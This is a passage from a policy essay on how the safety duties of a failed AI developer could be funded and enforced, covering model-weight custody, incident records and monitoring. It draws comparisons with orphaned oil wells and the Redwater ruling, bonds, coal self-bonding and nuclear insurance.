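Other companies may control a copy of the model or employ the people who understand it. The table shows what each company could do about the four duties if the developer closed.

| Company | Weight custody | Incident log and evaluation record | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Can lock or erase copies on its servers | Can preserve the files, but may be unable to read them | Can shut down the service; can review conversations only if it has access to them |
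| Investor with a licence | Can secure its own copy | Has only what the licence gave it | Can monitor its own use |
| Company that hired the staff | May employ people who know where the copies are | Its new employees can explain the tests | Has no access to the service |
| Deployer with a fine-tuned copy | Can secure its own copy | Has records of its own tests and incidents | Can monitor its own users |

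Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that US courts will mostly apply ordinary tort law to AI development until governments regulate it more fully. The most general tort is negligence, in which a victim must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and caused the harm. American courts do not usually require a company to protect strangers from someone else's crime unless the company helped create the danger or had some special responsibility for it. Negligence law also mainly compensates people after they have been hurt, so it is a poor way to get a server guarded at short notice.

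A **cloud host** could take a model offline within minutes, but current law does not generally require it to look after a failed developer's files. If the developer encrypted the weights and kept the key, the host can preserve or destroy them but cannot inspect them. Ramakrishnan lists storing model weights among activities outside the usual scope of products liability.

A cloud host's legal position is weaker if it has promised to manage the developer's security. Courts sometimes hold a company liable if it takes on a protective task that others rely on, then does it carelessly or stops without warning. A host that runs the model itself and sells access to its own customers would also find it harder to argue that it only rented out computers.

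SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down the machines that certain customers used to train or run powerful models. A regulator could have used that ability after a developer failed, but the bill would not have made the host a custodian.

An **investor with a licence**, such as Google in its 2024 deal with Character.AI, must look after any copy it received, under the licence and ordinary negligence law, but has no duty to find or protect the developer's other copies. Under the reasoning in *Bestfoods*, owning shares and watching the developer's finances would not change this. If the investor's own safety team had decided how the developer handled incidents, a victim would have a better argument that the investor shared responsibility.

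A **company that hires away the staff** does not take on the developer's legal duties. Losing the staff might cause the developer to fail, but employees are free to leave and are not property that a trustee can recover. If the same deal included a licence, the trustee could ask whether the developer got a fair price for it. The trustee could also use Bankruptcy Rule 2004 to question former engineers under oath about missing copies or passwords, but could not make them return to work. To protect the developer, the deal could require the new employer to lend back a few engineers if the developer later went bankrupt.

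A **deployer with a fine-tuned copy** may be able to keep using it. If a bankrupt developer rejects the licence, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code generally lets the deployer retain its rights to the technology as long as it keeps paying. The deployer cannot make the developer provide updates or support, so it could keep running a model that nobody will patch. If it learned of a dangerous fault and ignored it, a victim could sue it for negligence.

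The EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems are more explicit. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a deployer must monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents. If it cannot reach the provider, the Act's reporting rules for providers apply to the deployer. This would help if the provider had closed, but each deployer would know only about its own incidents, and nobody would have to collect the reports that all the provider's customers used to send it.

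### Would liability scare off lenders, hosts and buyers?

The main objection to making these companies take over is that they would stop dealing with AI developers. Suppose a host earns $5 million a year in profit from a developer, and expects a 1% chance each year of having to pay $2 billion because someone steals the developer's model. The expected cost is $20 million a year, so the host should refuse the customer or charge far more. Small developers would suffer most, because they rarely own data centres and are more likely to fail.

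Lenders' reaction to the *Fleet Factors* decision supports this objection, but probably overstates the long-term effect. According to Riker Danzig's *Federal Environmental Law Amended to Codify Lender Protections*, lenders already had considerable reassurance by 1996, because the EPA was following its old rule as a matter of policy and courts were reluctant to apply the decision's broad wording. It is hard to tell how many loans the liability prevented.

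Joint liability has not stopped oil companies from selling their platforms. BOEM notes that large companies often transfer ageing properties to smaller, less experienced companies, including private equity firms, and that there have been more than 30 bankruptcies among offshore leaseholders since 2009.

Supporters of wider liability reply that it gives companies with money a reason to watch those without it. Apache partly did this by demanding $500 million in security, although the amount was too low. Many other sellers did not. IPAA (2026), a trade group for independent oil producers, wrote that sellers could accept a lower price and require security from the buyer, but often preferred the cash. IPAA had a reason to stress this, because its members would benefit if regulators relied on the large former owners. Still, the record of bankruptcies suggests that liability alone gives sellers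 little reason to supervise a buyer for decades.

Liability for former owners can also make the current owner less careful. A comment published by Bud's Offshore Energy on a federal proposal warned that current leaseholders could set aside little money for decommissioning, file for bankruptcy and leave the work to companies that had not operated the site for decades. BOEM's 2026 proposal would exempt a leaseholder from providing extra financial security if a former owner had a good enough credit rating. A similar AI rule might let a small company buy a powerful model without saving any money for its custody, because the original developer would have to step in.

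A cloud host can monitor an AI developer more easily than a former owner can monitor an oil company, because the host sees unpaid bills and sudden changes in use while the developer is still operating. But if the law makes hosts liable for dangers they know about, they may avoid looking for them. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that developers may investigate and disclose fewer risks if the findings could be used against them in court.

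Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, so companies would no longer benefit from not looking for risks. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reported that support for applying it to AI companies was growing in October 2026, but warned that it could discourage open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Extending it to hosts and lenders would make the worry about credit and hosting much more serious.

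A limited duty would be easier to defend. The law could require a host to take a failed developer's files offline and keep them for 90 days while a regulator decided what to do with them. At two or three cents per gigabyte a month, storing a two-terabyte model would cost about $40 to $60 a month, too little to make a host turn AI developers away. Reviewing incidents and monitoring copies still in use would be expensive because they require staff. A parent company or former owner that earned money from the model would have less reason than a host to object to paying for that work.

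## What does the record of orphaned oil and gas wells show?

When a company fails and nobody else is liable for its safety work, either the public or the rest of the industry pays for that work, or it isn't done. Oil and gas regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. In 2019 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that a bankrupt oil company's money must go to cleaning up its wells before creditors receive anything. The number of orphaned wells in Alberta has still kept rising, because the ruling doesn't help when a failed company never set aside the money for cleanup.

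### How a well loses its owner

An oil or gas well usually produces most in its early years. As output falls, the original owner may sell it to a smaller company that can run it more cheaply. Once the well earns less than it costs to run, the owner is supposed to plug it and restore the land, but many owners leave it idle because plugging brings in no income. Dwayne Purvis, a former oil executive, called the work "burying money in the ground" in S&P Global's *US releases more funding to tackle growing inventory* (2026). If the owner then goes bankrupt, buyers take the productive wells and leave the rest to the state. An unplugged well can leak methane into the air and oil into groundwater.

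The law often let owners delay plugging their wells. Texas had no deadline for plugging a depleted well until 2025, when its legislature set one of 15 years. The state had 156,664 inactive wells in March 2026, according to the energy research group IEEFA (2026). Yewchuk (2026) explains in *The Orphan Well Association Annual Report 2025/2026* that Alberta, Canada's main oil province, did little between 2002 and 2020 to make companies close old sites or provide security for the cost. Companies accumulated 89,000 inactive sites and 100,000 where the land needed restoring. *No Well Left Behind*, a study of Alberta's unplugged wells by the Pembina Institute, an environmental group, found that 76% of the wells in its cash-flow analysis had a negative value.

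### Counts and costs

The United States had 141,959 documented orphaned wells in 2023, up from 92,203 in 2020, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Orphaned Wells Program Annual Report to Congress* (2025). Most of the increase came from better records and more inspections, not from newly orphaned wells. Another 250,000 to 740,000 undocumented orphaned wells may exist. The National Academies' *Technologies and Practices for Plugging and Remediating Orphan Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) gives a lower documented count of just under 118,000, and explains that many of the undocumented wells were drilled before any government regulated drilling.

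Recent local figures show the trend better. Those in the table come from S&P Global, the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Oilfield Cleanup Program Annual Report* (2025), Jaffe's *Colorado losing ground in fight to clean up* (2026), and Yewchuk.

| Place | Orphaned wells | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 12,345 (May 2026) | Up from 10,029 in August 2025 |
| Ohio | 2,533 (end of 2025) | 921 added and 480 plugged during the year |
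| Colorado | 994 (November 2026) | Operators may soon abandon another 1,200 |
| Alberta | 7,302 (July 2026) | Up from 4,200 in March |

Alberta's total rose so quickly because of one company, Long Run Exploration. In April 2026 its receiver gave up control of its remaining sites. The province then transferred 4,031 wells to the Orphan Well Association, which cleans up ownerless sites, according to the Alberta Energy Regulator (2026). It was the largest such transfer in Alberta's history (Pembina Institute, *Alberta's oil and gas cleanup problem is growing*, 2026). Yewchuk puts the number at 2,980, possibly because that count excludes wells that needed only land restoration.

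Plugging a well costs about $150,000 on average, with a range of $75,000 to $750,000, according to the Well Done Foundation, a non-profit that plugs wells. Texas has paid an average of about $12,000 a well since 1984, but that figure includes decades of lower prices, and IEEFA warns that costs are rising sharply. At $150,000 each, plugging every well in the Interior Department's count would cost about $21 billion.

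### What $4.7 billion has bought

Congress provided $4.677 billion for orphaned wells in 2021, most of it for grants to states. The Interior Department had distributed about $1.85 billion by September 2025. Its newest list, the *United States Plugged Orphaned Oil and Gas Well Dataset* (2026), contains 11,409 wells plugged with the money, or about 8% of documented orphaned wells, based on reports received by the end of January 2026. By the department's estimates, the first 10,000 or so wells plugged accounted for roughly 1% of the methane that all orphaned wells emit.

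The grants increased the pace in some states. News From The States reported that New Mexico, which used to plug 25 to 50 wells a year, plugged a record 114, and that a state official credited the record largely to federal money. But the Trump administration at first froze the state grants, and the Interior Department did not announce the rules for the next round until the end of May, in *Interior Unlocks Funds for Orphaned Well Clean Up* (2026). Texas aimed to plug 1,000 wells with its own money in fiscal 2025 and plugged 775.

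The programme has done less to prevent more wells from being orphaned. It included $700 million to help states improve their plugging standards and strengthen their regulation, but by June 2026 the department had not invited applications.

### Redwater's good and bad wells

Redwater Energy was a small Alberta company with 84 wells, seven facilities and 36 pipelines, according to the Alberta Energy Regulator's *Redwater Energy Corp. timeline of events and the Orphan Well Association* (2017). Only 19 of the wells were still producing, according to a judge's later ruling included in Alvarez & Marsal's *Book of Authorities of the Applicant* (2021). Redwater owed about C$5.1 million to its main lender, ATB. In May 2015 ATB had a court appoint the accounting firm Grant Thornton as receiver, and the firm became the bankruptcy trustee that October.

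Grant Thornton gave up 107 of Redwater's 127 licensed properties, according to Torys' *Redwater Appeal Dismissed in Favour of Creditors* (2017). It planned to sell the other 20 to pay creditors. The Alberta Energy Regulator, which licenses wells in the province, ordered Grant Thornton to plug the wells it had given up and refused to transfer the licences a buyer would need to operate the good ones. Plugging the spent wells would have cost more than the good ones were worth, so a win for the regulator would have left nothing for ATB.

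Two Alberta courts sided with Grant Thornton. Other receivers quickly took advantage of the first ruling. Between May 2016 and November 2017, they gave up about 1,600 licensed sites that would cost more than C$100 million to clean up (BOE Report, 2017).

Grant Thornton's case depended partly on an earlier Supreme Court of Canada decision about AbitibiBowater, an insolvent paper company that Newfoundland and Labrador had ordered to clean up old industrial sites. In that 2012 decision the court set a three-step test for whether a regulator's order is a claim, summarised by Girgis, Gurofsky and colleagues, in *Redwater's Continuing Impact on Canada's Energy Sector*:

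1. The regulator is acting as a creditor.
2. The duty already existed when the company became insolvent.
3. It is possible to put a monetary value on the duty.

The third step decided the AbitibiBowater case, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court holds environmental orders can be compromised in CCAA proceedings*. Law Times' *Orders issued by regulatory bodies may be provable claims in insolvency proceedings* explains that a court must decide at this step whether it is sufficiently certain that the regulator will do the work itself and then demand repayment. The judges thought Newfoundland and Labrador would do so, which made its orders claims, and the province had to wait with the other creditors.

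The Supreme Court of Canada decided Redwater's case in *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton Ltd* (2019), ruling 5–2 for the regulator. Chief Justice Richard Wagner held that a trustee who gives up a contaminated site avoids personal liability for it, but the bankrupt company's estate must still clean it up. Applying the first of the three steps, he found that the regulator was not a creditor, because it was enforcing a public duty and stood to gain no money. Nobody disputed the second step. On the third, he did not think it certain enough that the regulator would plug the wells itself and seek repayment.

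Justice Suzanne Côté dissented, joined by Justice Michael Moldaver. She thought that a regulator could act in the public interest and still be a creditor, and that the work was certain enough to be done at the regulator's expense. She also thought that federal bankruptcy law let the trustee walk away from the wells, and that Alberta's rules could not override it.

Redwater's assets had been sold or given up by then, and the sale money was held in trust. The court ordered that this money go to plugging and restoring the sites before any creditor was paid. US law normally puts the secured lender first. In the earlier invented example of a developer whose assets sold for $360 million, that left only about $2.3 million for $6 million of safety work. Under the *Redwater* rule, the safety work would get the full $6 million, and the lender would absorb part of the loss.

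### What happened after the ruling

Creditors soon tested the limits of *Redwater*. Manitok Energy had licences for 907 wells when it failed in 2018. Its receiver sold some of the properties to a buyer that took on their clean-up costs, which left about C$44.5 million of clean-up work on the others. Two contractors claimed about C$580,000 of the sale money for unpaid bills. In 2021 a judge ruled for them because Manitok was no longer responsible for cleaning up the sold properties, and the sale had closed before the regulator issued its clean-up orders for the rest.

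The Alberta Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2022, in its first ruling on such a dispute since *Redwater*, according to Maslen and Mersich's *Alberta Court Of Appeal Clarifies Application Of Redwater* (2022). An oil company's creditors therefore can't protect the proceeds of its good wells by selling the wells before the clean-up orders arrive.

Alberta courts have refused to extend the *Redwater* priority to others. In 2022 a judge held that it does not cover a town's claim for unpaid property taxes. In 2023 another judge gave similar priority to a private company in a dispute outside insolvency, but the Court of Appeal overturned that decision a year later. Business customers of a failed AI developer probably could not use *Redwater* to enforce a promise of monitoring either.

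Girgis and colleagues (a law professor and three insolvency practitioners) argue that *Redwater* destabilised lending to the industry. They report that lenders now investigate a borrower's clean-up duties more closely and lend more cautiously, which is hardest on small companies with ageing wells, but they don't measure how far lending fell. They also suggest that tighter finance contributed to a wave of failures after oil prices crashed in 2014, though much of that wave came before the 2019 decision.

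The regulator also became stricter about who could take over a licence. It now examines a company's finances and those of its affiliates, its compliance record, and whether its directors were involved in earlier insolvencies. This should keep more wells away from owners who can't afford to plug them. But Girgis and colleagues describe insolvency cases in which the regulator refused to let good wells be sold unless the buyer also took the rest or someone provided security. That made some sales impossible, so nobody took over any of the wells.

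The number of orphaned sites has not fallen, and the estimated cost of closing those in Alberta rose from at least C$650 million in 2021 to C$1.66 billion in July 2026. This increase is weak evidence against the *Redwater* rule, because most of the sites were already old and unfunded when the court ruled, and trustees would probably have abandoned more of them without the rule. The Alberta Energy Regulator acknowledges that many insolvent companies may not have enough money for all the closure work.

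### Who pays for orphans in Alberta?

The Orphan Well Association gets most of its money from a levy that the regulator sets each year on Alberta's solvent oil and gas companies. The levy raised C$144 million in 2025/26 and will raise C$154.6 million in 2026/27. At that rate, paying for the current orphans would take nearly 11 years, even if no more companies failed and the association had no debts. The association owes C$330 million to the federal and provincial governments, and Yewchuk expects insolvencies already under way to add at least C$350 million of work.

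According to Yewchuk, Alberta has an orphaned-well problem because companies accepted responsibility for orphaned wells in return for a light review of licence transfers. A company that sold worn-out wells to a weak buyer kept the whole price and no longer had to plug them. If the buyer failed, the seller paid only its share of the cleanup levy, as did companies that had been more careful.

The association compares its task to paying off a 30-year mortgage. Yewchuk objects that the amount owed has more than doubled since 2021, and argues that the fund should work like insurance, collecting money before companies fail. He calculates that making up for past underpayment in a single year would take a levy of about C$1.7 billion, roughly 11 times the current one. Companies could hardly pay that, and a much higher levy might bankrupt some weak ones. But waiting is also risky, because a fall in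 oil prices both creates more orphaned wells and weakens the companies that pay for them.

Oil and gas lobbying groups appoint five of the association's six board members. They don't set the levy, but Yewchuk thinks the regulator has long been too lenient with the industry. He asked the regulator how it calculated the levy and how long it expected the clean-up to take. It withheld the figures, saying in part that releasing them could harm the government's economic interests.

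### How far does the comparison with AI go?

**Number of sites.** Alberta has thousands of orphaned wells, while only a few companies train the most powerful models. A regulator could identify each model and inspect its security while the developer was still solvent. The total bill would also be much smaller, at least for custody. If one large developer failed and five others split the hypothetical $6 million a year of safety work equally, each would pay $1.2 million a year.

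With a levy on so few companies, the survivors would be paying to look after a competitor's model and would want to influence what happened to it. They might prefer deleting it to a sale that kept it on the market. A crash in AI investment could also weaken all of them at once, much as low oil prices weaken oil companies.

Plugging usually removes most of a well's danger in one job, and an engineer can estimate the cost within a range. Some plugs fail, however, and the National Academies recommend that states monitor the riskiest wells after plugging. They could not say how often plugs fail because the records are so poor. Custody of model weights lasts as long as a copy exists, and monitoring a live chatbot costs money every day. Deleting the weights is the closest thing to plugging a well, and would usually cost far less than custody or monitoring. Someone would still need to keep the incident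 log and evaluation record after deletion.

A leaking well does harm until a crew plugs it, but most of the damage builds up gradually. In August 2025, the Orphan Well Association expected to clear its backlog between 2037 and 2040. An intruder could copy an AI model's weights in hours, and no later spending would undo the theft. A fund for AI would therefore need engineers under contract before a developer failed.

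A failed developer could, like Redwater, own both assets that buyers want and assets they don't. Redwater had good wells as well as spent ones that hardly anyone would want. Several companies may bid for a developer's newest model, and its trustee might sell that model and leave behind the older ones, the incident log and the evaluation records. The *Redwater* rule would make the trustee use the proceeds from the sale to pay for the work on everything else. Creditors would object that the new model had nothing to do with the old ones, which is close to the argument the Manitok contractors lost on appeal.

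Hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells may be missing from state records, because companies drilled many of them before anyone had to report where they were. Regulators are now paying to find them, even though wells, unlike copies of a model, stay in one place. Requiring AI developers to keep a current list of every copy of their weights would cost little, and nobody could reliably reconstruct that list after the staff had left.

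### Which lessons carry over?

The most useful lesson for AI is to review transfers to weak owners. Before a developer sells a retired model to a small company, a regulator could check the buyer's finances, security staff and directors' records, much as Alberta's regulator now checks companies that want to take over wells. The review matters more for models than for wells because models attract more bidders, including some who would pay a high price but not protect the weights adequately.

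Alberta's regulator can block the sale of a well because operating one requires a licence. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require a licence to own model weights, so a state regulator could not block a sale of weights by refusing to transfer a licence. If legislators add a review of such sales, they should also publish the criteria and set a short deadline. Alberta's regulator once took 109 days to decide on a sale, instead of the usual 30, and then set conditions that the buyer could not meet. At the rate Character.AI was losing money before its sale, a delay of that length would have cost it about $30 million.

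The idle wells in Texas and Alberta also suggest that owners should deal with old assets while they can still pay. A rule could require developers to choose, within a fixed time after retiring a model, between deleting the weights and paying for their custody in advance. This would conflict with Anthropic's promise to preserve its released models for as long as the company exists, unless Anthropic set money aside. Old models are cheaper to keep than idle wells, since one secure facility can hold many of them, but each adds a set of weights that somebody must guard or delete if the company fails.

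The *Redwater* priority would be harder to extend to AI developers. It protects duties that a law or regulator imposes for the public's benefit, so a Canadian court could not apply it to a developer's voluntary promises. A regulator that plans to do the work itself and charge the estate also risks having its order treated as a claim, both under the AbitibiBowater test and under US law. Alberta partly avoids this by leaving the work to a separate association. An AI regulator could do the same by using a custodian that the industry funds but does not control.

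## Would bonds or insurance arranged in advance work for AI?

A bond or trust fund that a developer sets up while solvent could probably pay for guarding its weights and keeping its records after it fails, because the cost of that work is modest and fairly predictable. Insuring against a catastrophe is much harder, because one accident could cost more than any insurer will cover, and insurers have no past losses on which to base a price.

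### The judgment-proof problem

Someone who cannot pay the full damages a court might award is "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Since they can lose only $30,000, they will treat the accident as if it cost that much and take too little care. They may also take up a dangerous activity that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. They have little reason to buy insurance, because seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

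Ramakrishnan applies the same reasoning to a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion of damage. A basic safety programme costing $10 million would leave a 1% chance of the catastrophe, and an advanced one costing $50 million would leave a 0.5% chance. The extra $40 million is worth spending because it reduces the expected damage by $1 billion. But the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so under strict liability the advanced programme would reduce its own expected loss by just $25 million. The developer would therefore save money by choosing the basic programme.

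Ramakrishnan prefers negligence law partly for this reason. Under it, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, so the advanced programme might save it the whole $5 billion. Shavell agrees that the problem is milder under negligence law, but he shows that a company with few enough assets will still be careless, and a developer close to bankruptcy is such a company.

The problem also affects ordinary safety work. A developer has little reason to keep a good list of the copies of its weights if it expects the public to pay for tracking down stray ones. Requiring the developer to buy a guarantee for that cost, with a lower price when its list is in order, would give it a reason to maintain the list.

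### Six kinds of financial assurance

Regulators of mines, wells and waste sites accept several kinds of financial assurance. The simplest is a cash deposit, which the regulator can spend if the company fails to do the work. A trust fund is similar, but an independent trustee holds the money and the company can usually pay it in over several years.

With a surety bond, an insurer (the surety) promises to pay the regulator up to a fixed sum if the company does not perform its duty. Higginbotham, an insurance broker, explains that a surety that pays out, unlike an ordinary insurer, can recover the money from the company. The surety's risk therefore depends mostly on the company's finances. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the regulator on demand, and it normally reduces how much else the company can borrow.

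A parent guarantee is a promise by the company's owner to pay the cost. Under self-bonding, the company shows that its accounts are healthy and promises to pay it itself.

| Instrument | Who pays if the developer fails | Cost while it is healthy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | The regulator, from money it holds | The full amount, tied up | Expensive for a young company |
| Trust fund | The trustee | Regular contributions | Too small if the developer fails early |
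| Surety bond | The surety, up to the limit | A yearly premium | The surety may dispute the claim |
| Letter of credit | The bank, on demand | A yearly fee and less room to borrow | The bank may decline to renew it |
| Parent guarantee | The parent company | Very little | The parent may fail too |
| Self-bond | Nobody except the developer | Very little | Worth least when the regulator needs it |

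A surety or bank owes the money directly to the regulator, so the automatic stay does not normally prevent the regulator from collecting it. Creditors generally cannot reach money in a properly drafted trust either. Bonds and trusts therefore avoid most of the fight over which creditors are paid first. In the hypothetical bankruptcy above, the safety work cost $6 million but only $0.2 million was recovered for it as an ordinary claim. A bond would have covered the full cost. The bond's wording matters because insurers may dispute whether they have to pay. Fieldwood's bond insurers sued to avoid paying for the removal of its oil platforms, and a regulator with an unguarded model cannot wait for a lawsuit to end.

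### What a bonding rule did in Texas

The best evidence that these guarantees change behaviour comes from Texas, which in 2001 began requiring oil and gas drillers to buy cover for environmental costs they might not be able to pay. Insurers priced the cover according to each driller's finances and safety record. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used state records to compare small and large companies before and after the change. Large companies could already pay for most of the damage they might do, so the rule should have affected them little. Because the rule took effect for each company when it renewed its annual licence, Boomhower could also compare companies that came under it at different times.

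The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that small drillers committed noticeably fewer violations of the water-protection rules after the change, while large drillers' violations stayed about the same. Many small drillers also cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry. An earlier version of the study estimated that about 6% of producers left immediately, and that output fell by about 4% among the smallest 80% of those that stayed. Small companies also left fewer orphaned wells. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production, and Boomhower suggests that some of the production that stopped altogether may have been doing more harm than good.

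The bonds were small. A company with 100 or more wells had to provide only $250,000, which is at most $2,500 a well. The bonds improved drillers' behaviour because a surety could check a driller's record and charge that driller more or refuse to cover it. They were much less useful for paying to plug wells, and Texas still has thousands of orphaned wells.

An AI surety would find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones, because no regulator has routinely inspected how AI developers protect their model weights. Texas drillers had years of inspections and violations on file. A surety could still ask for an outside security audit, a list of all copies of the weights and a tested plan for shutting down, and a developer that could not produce these would at least have to explain why.

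### Bonds that are too small

Most bonds on oil and gas wells are too small to pay for the work they guarantee. For decades, a company could cover all its wells on federal land in a state with a single $25,000 bond. The US Government Accountability Office calculated that federal bonds averaged $2,122 a well in 2018, while plugging a well and restoring the land cost from about $20,000 to $145,000. *Managing Environmental Liability*, a study from the research institute Resources for the Future, found that state bonds were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an orphaned well in 11 of the 13 states it examined. Colorado once accepted a $60,000 bond for up to 100 wells, according to DeSmog's *With Bankruptcies Mounting, Faltering Oil and Gas Firms*.

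In 2024 the federal Bureau of Land Management raised its minimum bond for oil and gas wells to $150,000 for a single lease and $500,000 for all of a company's wells in a state. It estimated that plugging a well and restoring the site costs $71,000 on average, so the new statewide bond would pay for only about seven wells. The Trump administration ordered a review of the rule in 2025, so the higher minimums may not last.

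BOEM expected its 2024 rule for offshore drilling to add about $6.9 billion in security, but it proposed looser requirements in 2026. Opportune (2026), a consultancy that advises energy companies, argues against making offshore operators guarantee 100% of the cost. It points out that taxpayers have rarely had to pay, since former owners stay responsible. That argument does not apply to AI, because no US law makes a model's former owner guard the weights if the buyer fails.

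Bonds based on past costs can also be too small. The average well that Texas plugged between 2015 and 2020 was 2,231 feet deep, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*, while a modern shale well can be 10,000 feet deep and cost as much as $300,000 to plug. Similarly, a bond based on the cost of closing small chatbot companies would be too small for a frontier AI laboratory.

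### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Coal mining shows the risk of self-bonding. Under a 1977 federal law, states may accept a financially strong mining company's own promise to restore its land, called a self-bond, without any outside guarantee. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, three of the largest American coal producers, all used self-bonds, and all three filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016.

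Wyoming held promises from Alpha to cover $411 million in mine cleanup costs and from Arch to cover $486 million. During the bankruptcies, it agreed to accept priority claims of $61 million and $75 million, about 15% of the cost in each case. Wyoming could have demanded full replacement bonds, but the companies might then have closed and left the mines to the state.

Wyoming avoided a shortfall because the mines stayed open and the reorganised companies or their successors replaced the self-bonds with other security. If the companies had liquidated, the state would have been short by about $760 million. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office recommended that Congress end self-bonding for coal.

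Coal companies qualified for self-bonding on the basis of their past accounts, even though the value of their mines depended on the future price of coal. AI developers are at least as exposed to sudden change, since much of their value lies in models that quickly become outdated and staff who can leave. A regulator should therefore not accept a developer's own promise as security, however large the developer is. A guarantee from a parent company whose finances depend on the same models is only slightly better.

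### How large should a wind-down bond be?

The regulator first has to decide what the bond is for. Every time a developer with a dangerous model closes, somebody will have to guard its weights and keep its records, which is predictable work. A catastrophe may never happen, but it could cost thousands of times more. A single bond covering both would either be unaffordable or be used up by the first large claim, leaving no money to guard the weights.

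Take the invented developer whose safety work costs $6 million a year, and suppose that the work has to continue for five years after it fails. The total is $30 million, but the money earns interest while it waits. At 4% a year, the sum needed at the start is

$6 million × (1 − 1.04⁻⁵) ÷ 0.04 = about $26.7 million.

A fund of about $26.5 million, plus the interest it earns, would pay out $6 million at the end of each year for five years. A surety charging 2% a year would guarantee that amount for about $530,000 annually. For a riskier developer, the surety might charge 5%, or about $1.3 million. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so either premium would be a small part of the budget.

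The length of the job affects the price more than most other details. Ten years of the same work would need $48.7 million, and guarding the weights forever would need $150 million. If the rules let the custodian delete the weights after three months, the regulator might need only $1.5 million for those months plus the cost of verifying the deletion. Anthropic's promise does not guarantee that its models would be preserved if the company failed. A developer that wanted that guarantee could pay for the larger amount.

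The regulator would also need some of the money immediately. A surety may take weeks to investigate a claim, while a cloud host may close an unpaid account after a month or two. The developer could deposit $1.5 million in cash to cover the first three months and use a bond for the rest. The regulator should be able to collect as soon as the developer misses a duty, such as filing a monthly security report, without waiting for a bankruptcy petition that may come too late or never. The money would go to whoever takes custody of the weights and records.

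### Nuclear accidents and the Price-Anderson Act

American nuclear operators pay for predictable costs and catastrophic ones separately. They build up trust funds to dismantle their reactors, while the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that utilities had largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The Act directed all claims to the reactor's operator, required the operator to buy insurance and had the government cover losses above the insured amount. Insurers would not take on the risk individually, so they formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers.

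The pool now provides about $500 million of cover for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress would decide what else to do for the victims.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for the most advanced AI models. The developer alone would be liable for a catastrophe or a near miss, whether or not it was careless, up to a fixed limit, and it would have to carry insurance. Trout thinks a limit well above what the developer owns would still improve on current law, in which bankruptcy limits what victims can collect.

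The nuclear insurers monitor safety as well as paying claims. Their engineers inspect each plant, and the pool adds a surcharge if they find problems. A second insurer, which the utilities own jointly, requires its members to belong to the industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. After one utility ignored warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

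Insurers may also have judged the risk of a reactor accident better than the government. According to Trout, a 1981 study of their premiums found that they allowed for a serious accident about once every 400 years of reactor operation. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a later review found the insurers' figure more accurate. But the study appeared two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, so the insurers may have had evidence that the government's experts lacked.

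### Making AI companies pay for each other

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if one frontier developer causes a catastrophe it can't pay for, the others should cover the shortfall. Suppose the damage is $50 billion and the developer can pay $10 billion. The others would split the $40 billion shortfall using a formula that estimates each company's share of the industry's remaining risk, so a competitor with a 30% share would owe $12 billion. The formula might use computing power, the size of a company's models and its AI revenue. Friedman borrows the idea from state guaranty funds, which make solvent insurers pay the policyholders of a failed one.

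Friedman expects companies to watch each other more closely and share safety tools, since any of them might have to pay for a rival's accident. But each company might also take more risks because others would help pay. To address this, he would prefer to make competitors pay only after the responsible company has used up all its own assets.

That answer guarantees a bankruptcy just when the company's knowledge of its own model may be most needed. Friedman acknowledges this and warns that the failed company's staff and assets might go to less scrupulous owners. He suggests that competitors' payments could begin earlier, as loans the company would have to repay. This could keep the engineers at work, although regulators would have to defend rescuing a company that had just caused a disaster.

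Because there are only a few frontier developers, a very large accident could also bankrupt several of them at once. Investors would probably value every AI company less after a disaster, so each would owe its share of the damage just as raising money became difficult. The public might then have several sets of model weights to guard. A limit on each company's contribution, like the one in Price-Anderson, would reduce the risk of multiple bankruptcies but leave some victims unpaid.

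Friedman's scheme also pays nothing unless a court finds a developer liable, which courts may struggle to do if nobody could have foreseen what the model did. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes guarantee schemes, paid for at least partly by the AI industry, that would compensate people in such cases without a lawsuit. Such a fund would reach more victims than shared liability, but it would put less pressure on individual companies because it does not depend on finding anyone at fault.

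### When does insurance make a company safer?

Insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes. Trout argues that it reduces harm overall only when the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices more than make up for this. He expects the greatest benefit for catastrophes that hurt people who are not the company's customers, because they can't influence the company by refusing to buy an unsafe product. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which might profit if more developers had to buy insurance, although it did not pay for this research.

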